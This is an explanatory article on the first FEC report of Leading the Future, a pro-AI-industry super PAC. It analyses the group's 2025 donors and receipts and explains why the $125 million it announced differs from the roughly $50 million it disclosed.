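# Leading the Future's first FEC filing: the pro-AI super PAC's donors and receipts in 2025

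## What is Leading the Future, and what did it have to disclose in January 2026?

Leading the Future is an American super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with their campaigns. Investors and executives in the artificial intelligence industry launched it in August 2025 to help elect politicians who want one national set of AI rules instead of separate state ones. On 30 January 2026, the group announced that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and started the new year with $70 million, according to the Washington news outlet NOTUS. That afternoon it filed its first financial report with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which collects and publishes the accounts of federal campaigns. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows receipts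 of $50,310,579.36 and cash on hand of $39,271,171.77 at the close of the period.

The announcement covered a whole network, including a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, but the report covered only the money one committee had received. To interpret either figure, a reader needs to know how the group was formed and what each part must disclose under election law.

### The launch

The group went public on 25 August 2025. Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025) reproduces the press release, in which the founders said their mission was to keep the United States the world leader in AI. They planned to support candidates who shared a "pro-AI agenda" and oppose those who did not, in both primaries and general elections. They would start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio and expand nationwide during 2026.

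The launch stemmed from a dispute over federal preemption, meaning a national law that stops states from enforcing their own AI rules. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. According to *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had both supported the idea, but the Senate removed it after opposition from both parties. NOTUS counts two failed attempts in Congress that year to limit state AI laws. The November 2026 midterm elections gave the industry a chance to change who sat in Congress before the next attempt, and the size of the group's funds indicated how large an effort it could make.

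The moratorium would have affected a wide range of state AI legislation. In *Money in Politics Roundup*, published by the Brennan Center, a policy institute that favours tighter limits on political money, Massoglia (2025) gives as examples state bills to prevent discriminatory uses of AI, protect minors from manipulation and require transparency for consumers. Every senator except Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to strip the moratorium from the budget bill. The group's opposition to Alex Bores, one of its first targets, fits the same dispute over state AI law. Bores, a Democratic state assemblymember in New York who was running for Congress, had written one of the first state AI safety laws.

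Two political strategists, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, run Leading the Future. Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a digital consulting firm that works for Republicans, and was digital director of Mitt Romney's campaign. Vlasto was press secretary to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo when Cuomo was governor of New York. At the launch, they said a "vast force" wanted to slow AI down and create a patchwork of regulation, and they presented their group as a way to counter it.

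Vlasto had also been a spokesman since 2023 for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, on which Leading the Future is plainly modeled. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*, points to their shared staff and donors, and their shared use of super PACs alongside advocacy nonprofits. In 2024 Fairshake helped unseat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio and a critic of crypto, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. The crypto industry also supported Democrats. According to Massoglia, it spent $10 million each supporting Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona.

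By October 2025 Fairshake held $141 million, more than it and its two affiliated super PACs had spent on the whole 2024 election. A balance that large can influence lawmakers before anyone spends it, which probably helps explain why a group following the same model would publicise its total.

### Who promised what

The press release named as supporters Andreessen Horowitz; Greg Brockman, the president and co-founder of OpenAI, and his wife Anna; the investor Ron Conway; Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir who now runs the venture firm 8VC; and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. The release gave no amounts, but Massoglia gives them for the two largest pledges. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, pledged $50 million, and the Brockmans committed another $50 million. Those two pledges add up to the $100 million in the launch headlines,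 so anything Conway, Lonsdale and Perplexity promised was in addition to that.

Andreessen and Horowitz had given $70 million to crypto super PACs in the previous election cycle, so their $50 million pledge was not unusual for them. The Brockmans had never given nearly as much. Conway's involvement is a little surprising because he had given Fairshake $500,000 and then broken with it angrily in 2024 over its advertising against Brown. Meta, the owner of Facebook, did not join the group and pledged tens of millions of dollars to each of two political groups of its own.

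The founders wrote that more than $100 million in initial funding was "already committed", but a commitment is only a promise, which donors may pay at once, in instalments or not at all. News coverage soon lost this distinction. On launch day, SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) described $100 million "put towards the effort", and a day later Moore wrote that the group said it had "amassed" the sum. By 29 October, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the group had announced raising $100 million. Massoglia's wording that month, "anticipates raising", was more accurate.

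According to the FEC report, the super PAC itself had taken in $50.1 million in contributions when the Axios story appeared, and it received no more before the end of the year. Other parts of the network may have held more money by then, but readers in October had no official record to check the claim against.

### What each part of the network must publish

Since the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*, super PACs and advocacy nonprofits have become the usual channels for very large political gifts, as the Campaign Legal Center describes in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a study sharply critical of both. Leading the Future uses the two together, and their disclosure requirements are very different.

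The super PACs do the open electoral work, mainly through independent expenditures, which expressly support or oppose a candidate without coordination with a campaign. They can raise unlimited sums but must disclose where the money comes from. Under the rules in the FEC's *Recording nonconnected PAC receipts*, a committee must record the name, address, occupation and employer of any donor who gives more than $200 in a calendar year, along with the amount and date. It then itemises those gifts in its public report on Form 3X. The same rules apply to Think Big and American Mission, two affiliated super PACs that each received $5 million from Leading the Future in December 2025. Both filed their own reports on 30 January.

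Build American AI is the network's 501(c)(4) nonprofit, a type of tax-exempt advocacy group. It can run "issue ads" that name a candidate and praise or criticize that person's record on AI. According to NOTUS, as long as the ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the group only has to file an annual return with the Internal Revenue Service stating how much it raised in total. It does not have to disclose its donors publicly. Critics call this "dark money", and the label fits in that a donor could support the cause through Build American AI without appearing in an FEC report.

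Axios reported in October that the nonprofit would spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring. On 24 November it launched a $10 million campaign to press Congress for a national AI policy that would override state laws, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025).

The public can trace only a small part of that money. Leading the Future had to report its own payments to the nonprofit, and in 2025 it reported one, a donation of $500,000 on 9 October. (NOTUS can be read as saying the nonprofit received $5 million, the amount that went to each of the two super PACs, but the filing shows $500,000.) The November campaign alone had a budget twenty times that donation. The rest had to come from later transfers or other donors, and the public can't tell which.

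The launch plan also included state-level super PACs. These report under state disclosure rules, so their accounts would not appear in Leading the Future's federal report either.

### Why the figures came out only in January

The committee had received every contribution in the January report by 12 September 2025. Andreessen Horowitz's money arrived on 22 August, three days before the public launch, and the Brockmans' followed three weeks later. The public could not look up the amounts for more than four months after that. The delay came from the FEC's calendar, and the group broke no rule.

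According to the FEC's *2025 Semi-annual reports (PACs and parties)*, committees that file quarterly in an election year automatically switch to two reports a year when there is no regular federal election. The mid-year report covers January to June and is due on 31 July; the year-end report covers the rest of the year and is due on 31 January. Leading the Future's accounts begin on 15 August 2025, two weeks after the mid-year deadline, so its first report was the year-end one. As a new committee, it had to include all its activity from the start.

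The figures would have become public much sooner under a different filing schedule. Some committees report to the FEC monthly, by the 20th of the following month, so the August gifts would have been public by 20 September and the September gifts by 20 October. Even the quarterly schedule used in election years would have produced a report by 15 October, two weeks before Axios repeated the $100 million figure.

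The deadline fell on a Saturday, and the FEC does not extend deadlines for weekends, so electronic filers had until 11:59 p.m. that night. Leading the Future's report is time-stamped 3 p.m. the day before.

### How the FEC treats a pledge

A committee reports promised money only once it has received it. Under FEC guidance, a contribution is received on the day someone acting for the committee obtains possession of it, and the committee must use that date in its reports. If a donor promises $50 million in August and hands over half of it in September, the committee will report a $25 million contribution dated September. It will report the rest only after receiving it.

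The statute supports the same reading, though less clearly. Its definition of a contribution, as the FEC (2007) quoted it, covers any "gift, subscription, loan, advance, or deposit of money or anything of value" that someone makes to influence a federal election. "Subscription" is an old word for a promised sum, so the definition could arguably include a pledge. But in its *Amendments to Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971; Regulations Transmitted to Congress* (1980), the FEC explained that an agreement to spend money counts as an expenditure from the day someone makes the contract, promise or obligation. Its explanation of "contribution" in the same document has no matching clause for a promise to give.

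Leading the Future also did not report its pledges as money owed to it. It entered zero on the Form 3X line for debts and obligations owed to the committee.

Washington State requires campaigns to report any pledge of $150 or more, written or oral, and counts it towards the donor's total, according to the Washington Public Disclosure Commission's *Pledges*. A similar federal rule would have put on record what each donor had promised Leading the Future, and readers could have worked out how much each still had to pay. Of the $100 million that the Brockmans and the two founders of Andreessen Horowitz had pledged, the federal filing shows only the half that had reached the super PAC by 31 December. The other half may still have been unpaid or may have gone elsewhere in the network.

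## Who gave the money, and how much?

Almost all of the $50.3 million came from one venture capital firm and one married couple. Leading the Future reported four contributions, and the rest of its receipts were bank interest.

| Source | Date received | Amount | Share of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A16Z Capital Management, LLC (Andreessen Horowitz) | 22 August 2025 | $25,000,000.00 | 49.90% |
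| Greg Brockman | 12 September 2025 | $12,500,000.00 | 24.95% |
| Anna Brockman | 12 September 2025 | $12,500,000.00 | 24.95% |
| Perplex AI Inc. (Perplexity) | 22 August 2025 | $100,000.00 | 0.20% |
| Total contributions | | $50,100,000.00 | 100% |
| Bank interest (four payments) | 1 October to 1 December 2025 | $210,579.36 | |
| Total receipts | | $50,310,579.36 | |

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, an independent tracker of political spending, gives the same dates for the firm's and the Brockmans' money. Chain Bridge Bank in McLean, Virginia, paid the interest. The largest interest payment, $106,418.30 on 3 November, equals an annual rate of roughly 2.5% if it covers October.

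Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans together gave 99.8% of the contributions. Perplexity gave the other 0.2%, less than half of what the committee earned in interest. The committee reported no money from political parties, other PACs, or donors whose gifts were too small to itemise.

Other large super PACs also depend on a few donors. Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, took in $52.2 million in 2025 (FEC, 2026). According to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*, $52 million of that came from one company owned by the investor George Soros. MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Donald Trump, has a somewhat wider donor base. The Brennan Center found that gifts of $5 million or more made up 62% of its funds, compared with 99.8% of Leading the Future's contributions.

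### Why some outlets name the firm and others its founders

The Andreessen Horowitz gift appears as three entries in the filing. The first is $25 million from A16Z Capital Management, LLC, with the note "see attribution below". The other two are $12.5 million from Ben Horowitz and $12.5 million from Marc Andreessen, both dated 22 August and marked "partnership attribution".

The founders' entries are memo entries, which give information about a gift but do not add to the total. Federal rules treat a contribution from a partnership, or from a limited liability company taxed as one, as coming from both the firm and its partners. The committee therefore has to report the firm that paid and the people behind it, and here it split the whole gift equally between two of them.

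The filing's totals confirm that the two founders' entries are not separate gifts. The founders are listed on the same page as Perplexity, and that page's subtotal is $100,000, the amount of Perplexity's gift alone. If the founders' entries were separate gifts, the committee's contributions would total $75.1 million instead of $50.1 million.

News coverage drew on different entries. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) names the two founders as donors of $12.5 million each. NOTUS follows the super PAC's own description in listing the firm among the main donors, but also reports that Andreessen and Horowitz "each personally gave" $12.5 million. Naming either the firm or the founders is fair, but "personally" goes slightly beyond the filing, which shows that the firm made the payment and that the law attributes it to the founders. The filing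 does not show whether the cost fell on the founders' own shares of the business.

It is easy to count the same $25 million twice by counting both the firm and its founders as donors. Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026), which asks the FEC to investigate how Think Big and American Mission report their spending, lists Leading the Future's funders as Andreessen at $25 million and Horowitz at $25 million, "as well as" their firm at $50 million. These sums include a second round of gifts in February 2026. With the Brockmans and Perplexity, the list adds up to $125.1 million.

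The committee had in fact raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026, according to *Leading the Future*, part of a campaign finance tracker run by Transformer, a publication on AI politics. The inflated total is about $50 million higher because it counts the founders' money twice. That total is close to the $125 million the group announced in January, but the double counting can't explain the announced figure. The announcement covered 2025, and half of the founders' money on this list arrived later.

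### "Information requested per best efforts"

The Brockmans' entries are less complete than the others. Greg Brockman's lists his employer, OpenAI, and his job, president and co-founder, but has "information requested per best efforts" in place of his address. Anna Brockman's has the same phrase in place of her address, employer and occupation.

The phrase comes from an FEC rule that applies when a donor has not supplied the details a committee must report. The FEC treats the report as compliant if the committee made its "best efforts" to get the details, which means that the treasurer asked for them when soliciting the gift and again within 30 days of receiving it. If the donor supplies the details later, the committee must report them.

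The wording is therefore routine and does not point to a hidden donor. It still looks odd here, since the committee presumably knew how to reach a couple who had just given it $25 million. The Brockmans may not have wanted their home address in a public database. Andreessen's entry avoids that problem by listing a post office box. The missing details matter little for Greg Brockman, whose employer is on the record, but for Anna Brockman the filing gives only a name, a date and an amount.

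### Two backers who gave through the affiliates

On the day of the filing, Leading the Future named the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale among its main donors of 2025. Neither appears in its report, because their money went to the two affiliated super PACs.

Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big, which supports Democrats. Citation Needed dates the gift to 21 October 2025, six days after Think Big registered with the FEC. American Mission, which supports Republicans, received $250,000 from Lonsdale Enterprises, Inc. The Campaign Legal Center says Lonsdale apparently controls the company, and notes press reports that he had earlier used it to give $1 million to America PAC, a pro-Trump super PAC. A search for Lonsdale as an individual donor could therefore miss the gift.

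Each man gave to one party's side of the network, whereas a gift to Leading the Future itself could have gone to either. This may have mattered to Conway, who had broken with Fairshake over its attacks on a Democrat. But Think Big can still oppose Democrats in primaries, so giving to it did not guarantee that the money would only help Democrats.

These two gifts, disclosed in the affiliates' reports, bring outside contributions to the network's three federal super PACs in 2025 to $50.85 million, excluding transfers between them. Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans still account for 98.3% of that total.

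### What the donors have at stake

Every disclosed donor has a financial or professional connection to AI or to investing in technology. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, invests in AI companies. The Campaign Legal Center argues that people deeply invested in developing and profiting from AI have a clear interest in how governments regulate it. That is hard to dispute, and the national framework Leading the Future wants would directly affect the donors' businesses. The donors may still be sincere about the policy, since people who build or fund a technology often believe that regulation will hold it back.

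The September 2025 gifts were a sharp change for the Brockmans. According to NBC News' *New megadonors with major business before the government back Trump's super PAC*, Greg Brockman's largest earlier gifts were a handful of $2,700 contributions, including ones to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign in 2016 and to Patrick McHenry, then a Republican congressman, in 2018. His gift to Leading the Future was more than 4,600 times as large as any of these. The Information reported that his political giving surprised some people close to him, according to NOTUS.

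In the same month, the couple gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc. This also came as $12.5 million from each of them on the same day, according to Lubin's *Trump’s biggest donors in 2025 were AI CEOs, a TikTok board member*. Bloomberg Law's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) credits the whole amount to Greg Brockman and puts MAGA Inc.'s fundraising for the second half of 2025 at $102 million, so the couple provided about a quarter of that total.

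The two gifts were equal in size, but a gift to Leading the Future fits a donor who cares mainly about AI policy, while MAGA Inc. supports the president's political operation as a whole. By November 2025, Fortune (2025) described Brockman as a constant presence in public life, appearing with Trump in Tokyo and at dinner in the White House.

Brockman wrote on X on New Year's Eve that he and his wife had started "getting involved politically" that year to support policies that advance American innovation, and to support dialogue between government and the technology sector. CNN's *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile* quotes him praising the administration's "willingness to engage directly with the AI community". He also wrote that the United States must work closely with builders, researchers and entrepreneurs to develop AI responsibly and stay competitive. When NOTUS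 asked about the donations, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to this post.

The post explains the gift to Leading the Future fairly well, but it explains less clearly why the same reasons called for an equal sum to a super PAC whose purposes go far beyond AI. Critics can point to administration actions that have suited the industry. NBC News notes that Trump announced new AI infrastructure investment by OpenAI and others on his first full day in office, and in December 2025 signed an order aimed at superseding state AI policies. But the investment announcement came eight months before the Brockmans' gifts, so the administration was already friendly to OpenAI when they gave. The timing fits both donors rewarding a president they agreed with and donors seeking influence, and it gives little reason to prefer either account.

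### OpenAI is not a donor in the filing

OpenAI appears in the filing only as Greg Brockman's employer. The company gave nothing to Leading the Future in 2025, so calling the group "backed by OpenAI" is inaccurate if it means the company funded it.

Brockman made the same point in May 2026, after Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, criticised part of an Illinois AI bill. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting* reports that he responded to claims that OpenAI was funding the super PAC by saying the money was his and his wife's. On 1 June, OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had not donated to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, had no employee-funded PAC, and did not direct Leading the Future or have any view into its operations.

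Other OpenAI executives' giving supports the claim that this was a personal decision. Gizmodo found that only a handful of them made political contributions in 2025, mostly of a few thousand dollars. The chief executive, Sam Altman, gave at most $7,000 to any one recipient, and his largest gifts went to Democratic committees. Nobody else at the company appears in Leading the Future's filing.

OpenAI and the super PAC are not completely separate, though. Gizmodo also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, took part in early conversations about founding the group. An FEC report would not show that kind of involvement because it records only money.

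OpenAI's statement covers super PACs, candidates and campaigns, but does not mention donations to advocacy nonprofits. In September 2026 the Campaign Legal Center listed OpenAI among AI developers and individuals who had together given over $180 million to industry super PACs and "dark money" groups. If that is right, the company must have given after its June statement or to a group the statement did not cover. Neither would change the January filing, in which Greg and Anna Brockman are the only donors with a known tie to OpenAI's leadership.

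## Why did the group announce $125 million when its filing showed $50.3 million?

Theodore Schleifer of The New York Times explained on the day of the filing that the $125 million covered "contributions and commitments" and included the nonprofit's money. The $50.3 million in the FEC report excludes unpaid commitments and gifts to the nonprofit.

The group does not appear to have published a breakdown. NOTUS attributes the $125 million and the $70 million in cash to the committee, but does not split the money into paid and unpaid. A fairly close estimate is still possible because the network's three federal super PACs all filed reports, and the network must have either spent or still held any money it had received by the end of the year.

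### The contributions in FEC reports

The comparison starts from the $50.85 million in outside contributions that the three federal super PACs reported.

| Item | Millions |
|---|---|
| Contributions to Leading the Future | $50.10 |
| Ron Conway's gift to Think Big | $0.50 |
| Lonsdale Enterprises' gift to American Mission | $0.25 |
| Outside contributions in FEC reports | $50.85 |
| Total the group announced | $125.00 |
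| Amount outside FEC reports | $74.15 |

Bloomberg Law reported that the group raised $50.8 million, close to the $50.3 million in the filing. About 59% of the announced $125 million therefore does not appear in any FEC report.

The three super PACs' receipts add up to about $61 million, but that total counts $10 million twice. Think Big reported receiving $5.5 million and American Mission $5.25 million. Of each amount, $5 million came from their parent committee, Leading the Future, which had received the money from Andreessen Horowitz, the Brockmans and Perplexity.

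The risk of double counting grew during 2026 as Leading the Future passed more of its funds to affiliates. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), a page of its campaign finance tracker, shows that the affiliate of that name had raised $25.03 million by 14 October, $24.5 million of it from Leading the Future.

The same problem probably explains why two figures for spending by Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, and its allies differ so widely. NBC News Clone's *AI, crypto and Trump super PACs stash millions to spend on the midterms* (2026), a copy of an NBC News story, says that Fairshake and two allied groups spent $290 million in 2024. But the $141 million Fairshake held in October 2025 supposedly exceeded everything the three had spent on the 2024 election, which would put their spending at less than half that figure. The higher figure probably counts some money twice, once when Fairshake gave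 it to an ally and again when the ally spent it.

Double counting cannot explain Leading the Future's $125 million figure, though. The group transferred $10.5 million within its network in 2025, including the donation to the nonprofit. Even if it had counted all of that twice, more than $63 million would still be missing from the FEC reports.

### What the committee spent

Leading the Future paid out $11,039,407.59 in 2025, and 95% of it went to other parts of its own network.

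| Recipient | Purpose | Date in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Mission | Contribution | 15 December | $5,000,000.00 |
| Think Big | Contribution | 15 December | $5,000,000.00 |
| Build American AI | Donation | 9 October | $500,000.00 |
| Prusik Partners LLC | Management consulting, legal fees, website services and other costs | Seven payments, 7 October to 11 December | $385,698.84 |
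| Schoen Survey Research LLC | Polling | 28 October | $89,000.00 |
| Crosby Ottenhoff Group | Compliance consulting | Four payments, 26 September to 23 December | $37,168.75 |
| Wiley Rein LLP | Legal fees | Three payments, 9 October to 11 December | $27,440.00 |
| Payments too small to itemise | Operating costs | | $100.00 |
| Total | | | $11,039,407.59 |

The filing's totals rule out the $5 million donation to Build American AI that NOTUS's wording suggests. That donation would have left the committee with about $34.8 million in cash, but it reported $39.3 million.

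Operating costs were $539,407.59, about 1% of contributions. More than 70% of that went to Prusik Partners, a company in Henderson, Nevada, where the committee also has its address. Several of these payments covered more than one kind of expense. The largest, $147,377.34 on 7 October, was for management consulting, a bank fee, a subscription and travel, with no breakdown in the filing. The filing lists no payments to Moffatt or Vlasto by name, or to Moffatt's firm, Targeted Victory.

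The committee reported no independent expenditures, even though its network had already entered two House primaries, opposing Bores in New York and supporting Chris Gober, a lawyer for Elon Musk, in Texas. The committee raises the money and its affiliates buy the advertising, so its own expenditures are a poor measure of the network's activity. According to the Campaign Legal Center, American Mission began making independent expenditures in December 2025. By late April 2026 the committee had still reported none, while the two affiliates had reported a combined $9.1 million.

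### Where the $70 million in cash was

Leading the Future held $39,271,171.77 on 31 December. Think Big had nearly $5.4 million and American Mission about $5 million, according to NOTUS. Bloomberg Law gives the combined balance as $49.6 million.

NOTUS also lists American Mission's cash as $5.25 million in one place, but that is the total it had received. If American Mission had still held all of it, the three committees' combined cash would have been about $49.9 million. The two affiliates had received $10.75 million and held about $10.3 million, so they had spent only about $400,000.

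The three balances total about $20.4 million less than the $70 million in cash on hand that the group announced. Unpaid pledges should not explain the gap, because cash on hand includes only money already received. If the group's figure was accurate, the rest of the money was in parts of the network that do not report to the FEC.

American Mission Florida, a state-level committee that has supported Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor, almost certainly held none of the missing cash at the end of 2025. The Campaign Legal Center searched Florida's campaign finance database and found that Leading the Future was the committee's only contributor, and Leading the Future's federal report shows no payment to it in 2025. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Leading the Future gave the committee $3 million in the first quarter of 2026.

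That makes Build American AI the most likely holder of the $20.4 million. NOTUS refers to "nonprofit advocacy groups" in the plural, so another organisation may have held some of the money, but Build American AI is the only one it names. If Build American AI held it all, nearly all of it must have come directly from donors whose names do not have to be public, because Leading the Future had given the nonprofit only $500,000. Those donors could also have given to the super PACs, or they could appear in none of the filings.

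### How much donors had yet to pay

If the network had raised $125 million and had $70 million left, it had either spent the other $55 million or not yet received it. That means roughly $55 million at most was still unpaid.

The three super PACs had spent just under $1 million outside the network. So if donors had paid the full $125 million, the nonprofit and any other parts that don't report to the FEC would have had to spend about $54 million by the end of December. That is very unlikely, because Build American AI's $10 million advertising campaign had begun only on 24 November. If the nonprofit had spent between nothing and $10 million by the end of the year, unpaid commitments would have been roughly $44 million to $54 million.

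The launch pledges fit this range well. The Brockmans and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz pledged $100 million, and half of it had not reached the super PAC by the end of the year. If all of that $50 million was still unpaid, the $125 million breaks down as follows.

| Part of the announced total | Millions | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Outside contributions to the three federal super PACs | $50.85 | FEC reports |
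| Unpaid halves of the two $50 million pledges | $50.00 | Inference |
| Remainder, probably money given to the nonprofit | $24.15 | Inference |

This breakdown also fits the cash figures. The nonprofit would have received about $24.7 million, including the parent's $500,000 donation. If it still had $20.4 million at the end of December, it had spent a little over $4 million, which is plausible for an organisation five weeks into a $10 million campaign. On this estimate, donors had paid about $75 million of the $125 million.

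The exact split could be wrong, but the conclusion that a large part of the $125 million was unpaid is much safer. The group's totals are rounded, and a difference of a few million dollars would change the nonprofit's implied spending considerably. The remainder could also include further pledges. The totals also don't show who still owed money. For example, the Brockmans could have given their second $25 million to the nonprofit, in which case other donors' promises would make up more of the unpaid amount.

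The group's next announcement provides some further evidence that the January figure included commitments. In April 2026, according to Axios, the group said its network had raised more than $140 million to date, at least $15 million more than in January. But Leading the Future alone had received $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz in the first quarter. If all of that was new, the total should have reached at least $150 million, and the group would probably have said so. The January figure therefore seems likely to have already included at least part of the $25 million as a commitment.

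### How the cash compares with other groups

Leading the Future started 2026 with far less money than the largest super PACs. The table compares its three possible cash figures with other groups' balances, as reported by NBC News Clone.

| Group | Main purpose | Cash at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| MAGA Inc. | Supports Donald Trump | $304 million |
| Fairshake and allied groups | Support the crypto industry | Nearly $194 million |
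| Senate Leadership Fund | Supports Senate Republicans | $100 million |
| United Democracy Project | Supports pro-Israel candidates | Almost $96 million |
| Leading the Future's whole network, as announced | Supports national AI rules | $70 million |
| Congressional Leadership Fund | Supports House Republicans | $54.5 million |
| Leading the Future and its two federal affiliates | Supports national AI rules | $49.6 million |
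| House Majority PAC | Supports House Democrats | $46 million |
| Leading the Future alone | Supports national AI rules | $39.3 million |

With $70 million, the group appears richer than either party's main House super PAC, but the $39.3 million in its own account puts it behind both. The best figure for a comparison with Fairshake and its allies is $49.6 million, because both totals then cover a parent super PAC and its affiliates. On that basis, the crypto groups had almost four times as much.

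The $70 million is hard to compare with the other groups' balances because, unlike those balances, it probably includes a nonprofit's money. MAGA Inc., for example, has an allied nonprofit, Securing American Greatness. It reportedly began 2025 with almost $84 million and gave MAGA Inc. more than $21 million during the year, according to the Brennan Center's *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026). Any money the nonprofit still held at the end of the year would be in addition to the super PAC's $304 million.

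The $305 million in the Brennan Center's title is what MAGA Inc. had raised since the 2024 election, while the $304 million in the table is what it had left. The figures are close because the super PAC had spent so little. Its only election spending in that time was $1.7 million to support a Republican in a special House election in Tennessee.

Leading the Future's main opponents also keep most of their money outside FEC reports. Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI safety and transparency rules, had more than $50 million in cash in April 2026, according to Brad Carson, one of its leaders. Anthropic, an AI developer that competes with OpenAI, had given it $20 million and was its only disclosed donor. Axios reports that the three super PACs tied to the nonprofit together held about $2.8 million at the end of March. The public could therefore check a much larger share of Leading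 the Future's cash than of its opponents'.

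## How did the press and critics respond, and did the promised money arrive?

On 30 January 2026, some news outlets led with the $125 million in the group's announcement and others with the roughly $50 million in the FEC filings. Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans had each pledged $50 million at launch and had paid the super PAC half of that by then. The firm's side paid its remaining $25 million within weeks, but the Brockmans decided not to pay theirs.

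### Which figure each outlet led with

Leading the Future gave its news release to Axios first. Axios reported that the super PAC had raised more than $125 million, in a story by Maria Curi that is copied in Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI, a16z cash flows to AI super PAC*. CNBC also reported the $125 million. Axios also reported that the super PAC had more than $70 million in cash, but that figure covered the whole network, and the super PAC's own account held $39.3 million.

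Axios also reported that the $125 million included a "$100 million haul" the group had already announced, presumably the launch pledges. This supports the estimate that about $50 million of the January total was still unpaid. But few readers would have concluded this from the story, because "haul" suggests money already received.

Bloomberg Law based its story on the filings instead. The story appeared at 5:17 p.m. Washington time, a little over two hours after Leading the Future filed, and led with the $50.8 million the super PACs had raised. NBC News also used FEC figures in its roundup of super PAC finances.

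NOTUS published its story from the announcement and added the FEC figures that afternoon. It kept the $125 million in the first sentence and put the $50.3 million in the fourth paragraph, without explaining the difference. Schleifer explained in The New York Times that the $125 million included commitments.

The announcement came at most several hours before the filing, but its larger numbers continued to circulate. In April, Sludge's *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (2026) contrasted what the network reported to the FEC with what it "claimed". But in November, Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, repeated a WIRED report that the group had launched with around $100 million. The main super PAC had received only $75.8 million by 30 June 2026, ten months after its launch, according to Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI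 Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*.

### Reactions in January

Moffatt and Vlasto, the group's leaders, said that leadership in AI would define economic growth, national security and America's place in the world economy, and that lawmakers could not afford to be "distracted by demagoguery". They said the group would help candidates who understood this. In the announcement, they did not say how much of the $125 million donors had paid.

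Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-founded the rival network Public First, told NOTUS that the money would not be enough. He argued that AI is a general-purpose technology on which everyone has a view, so "you can't just hope to co-opt a complacent public". If he is right, the Fairshake model might not transfer well to AI from crypto, which affects far fewer voters.

Alex Bores, the New York candidate the group opposed, accused its backers of wanting "unbridled control" over the workforce, education, utility bills and the climate. The group's stated aim, a national framework for AI, is much narrower. Bores had also spoken to NOTUS earlier in January, so he was responding to the group's campaign, not its finances.

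### The White House had objected to the launch

The White House had complained even earlier. *'Slap in the face'*, NBC News Clone's copy of an October 2025 NBC News story, reports that officials were annoyed because the group had not consulted them and planned to support candidates from both parties. Democrats needed to gain only three seats to win the House, and Trump's officials did not want his own donors helping Democrats do so. The officials also objected to Vlasto's past work for Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate.

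One official said that donors should "think twice about getting on the wrong side of Trump world" and that the White House was monitoring who was involved. Another person familiar with the White House's thinking called the effort a "slap in the face" because Trump had already done so much for the industry. Andreessen, Brockman, Lonsdale and Conway did not respond to NBC's requests for comment.

The warning came a month after the Brockmans gave an equal amount to MAGA Inc. Despite the warning, Andreessen Horowitz gave to Leading the Future again in 2026.

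Some of the president's allies built an alternative, Innovation Council Action. In April 2026 Axios described it as a nonprofit, backed by White House adviser David Sacks, that planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to support.

### Opposition grew during 2026

In April, Axios reported Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action, the nonprofit in Carson's network, alongside Leading the Future's finances, but did not describe the gift as a response to the January disclosure. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of FEC records for The Intercept, reports that Anthropic stipulated that the nonprofit could not spend Anthropic's money on elections.

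The rival network linked its later fundraising to Leading the Future's activity. On 30 June, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that $20 million of the group's stated total had come in during the previous ten days. The organisers credited a backlash against spending by pro-AI super PACs to oppose candidates who favour regulation.

Public First Action's $80 million is no easier to check than Leading the Future's $125 million. The three super PACs tied to it held only about $2.1 million in total at the end of June, based on the balances in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The public could see where some of the rest went, including nearly $10 million that the nonprofit gave to its Democratic super PAC in the second quarter.

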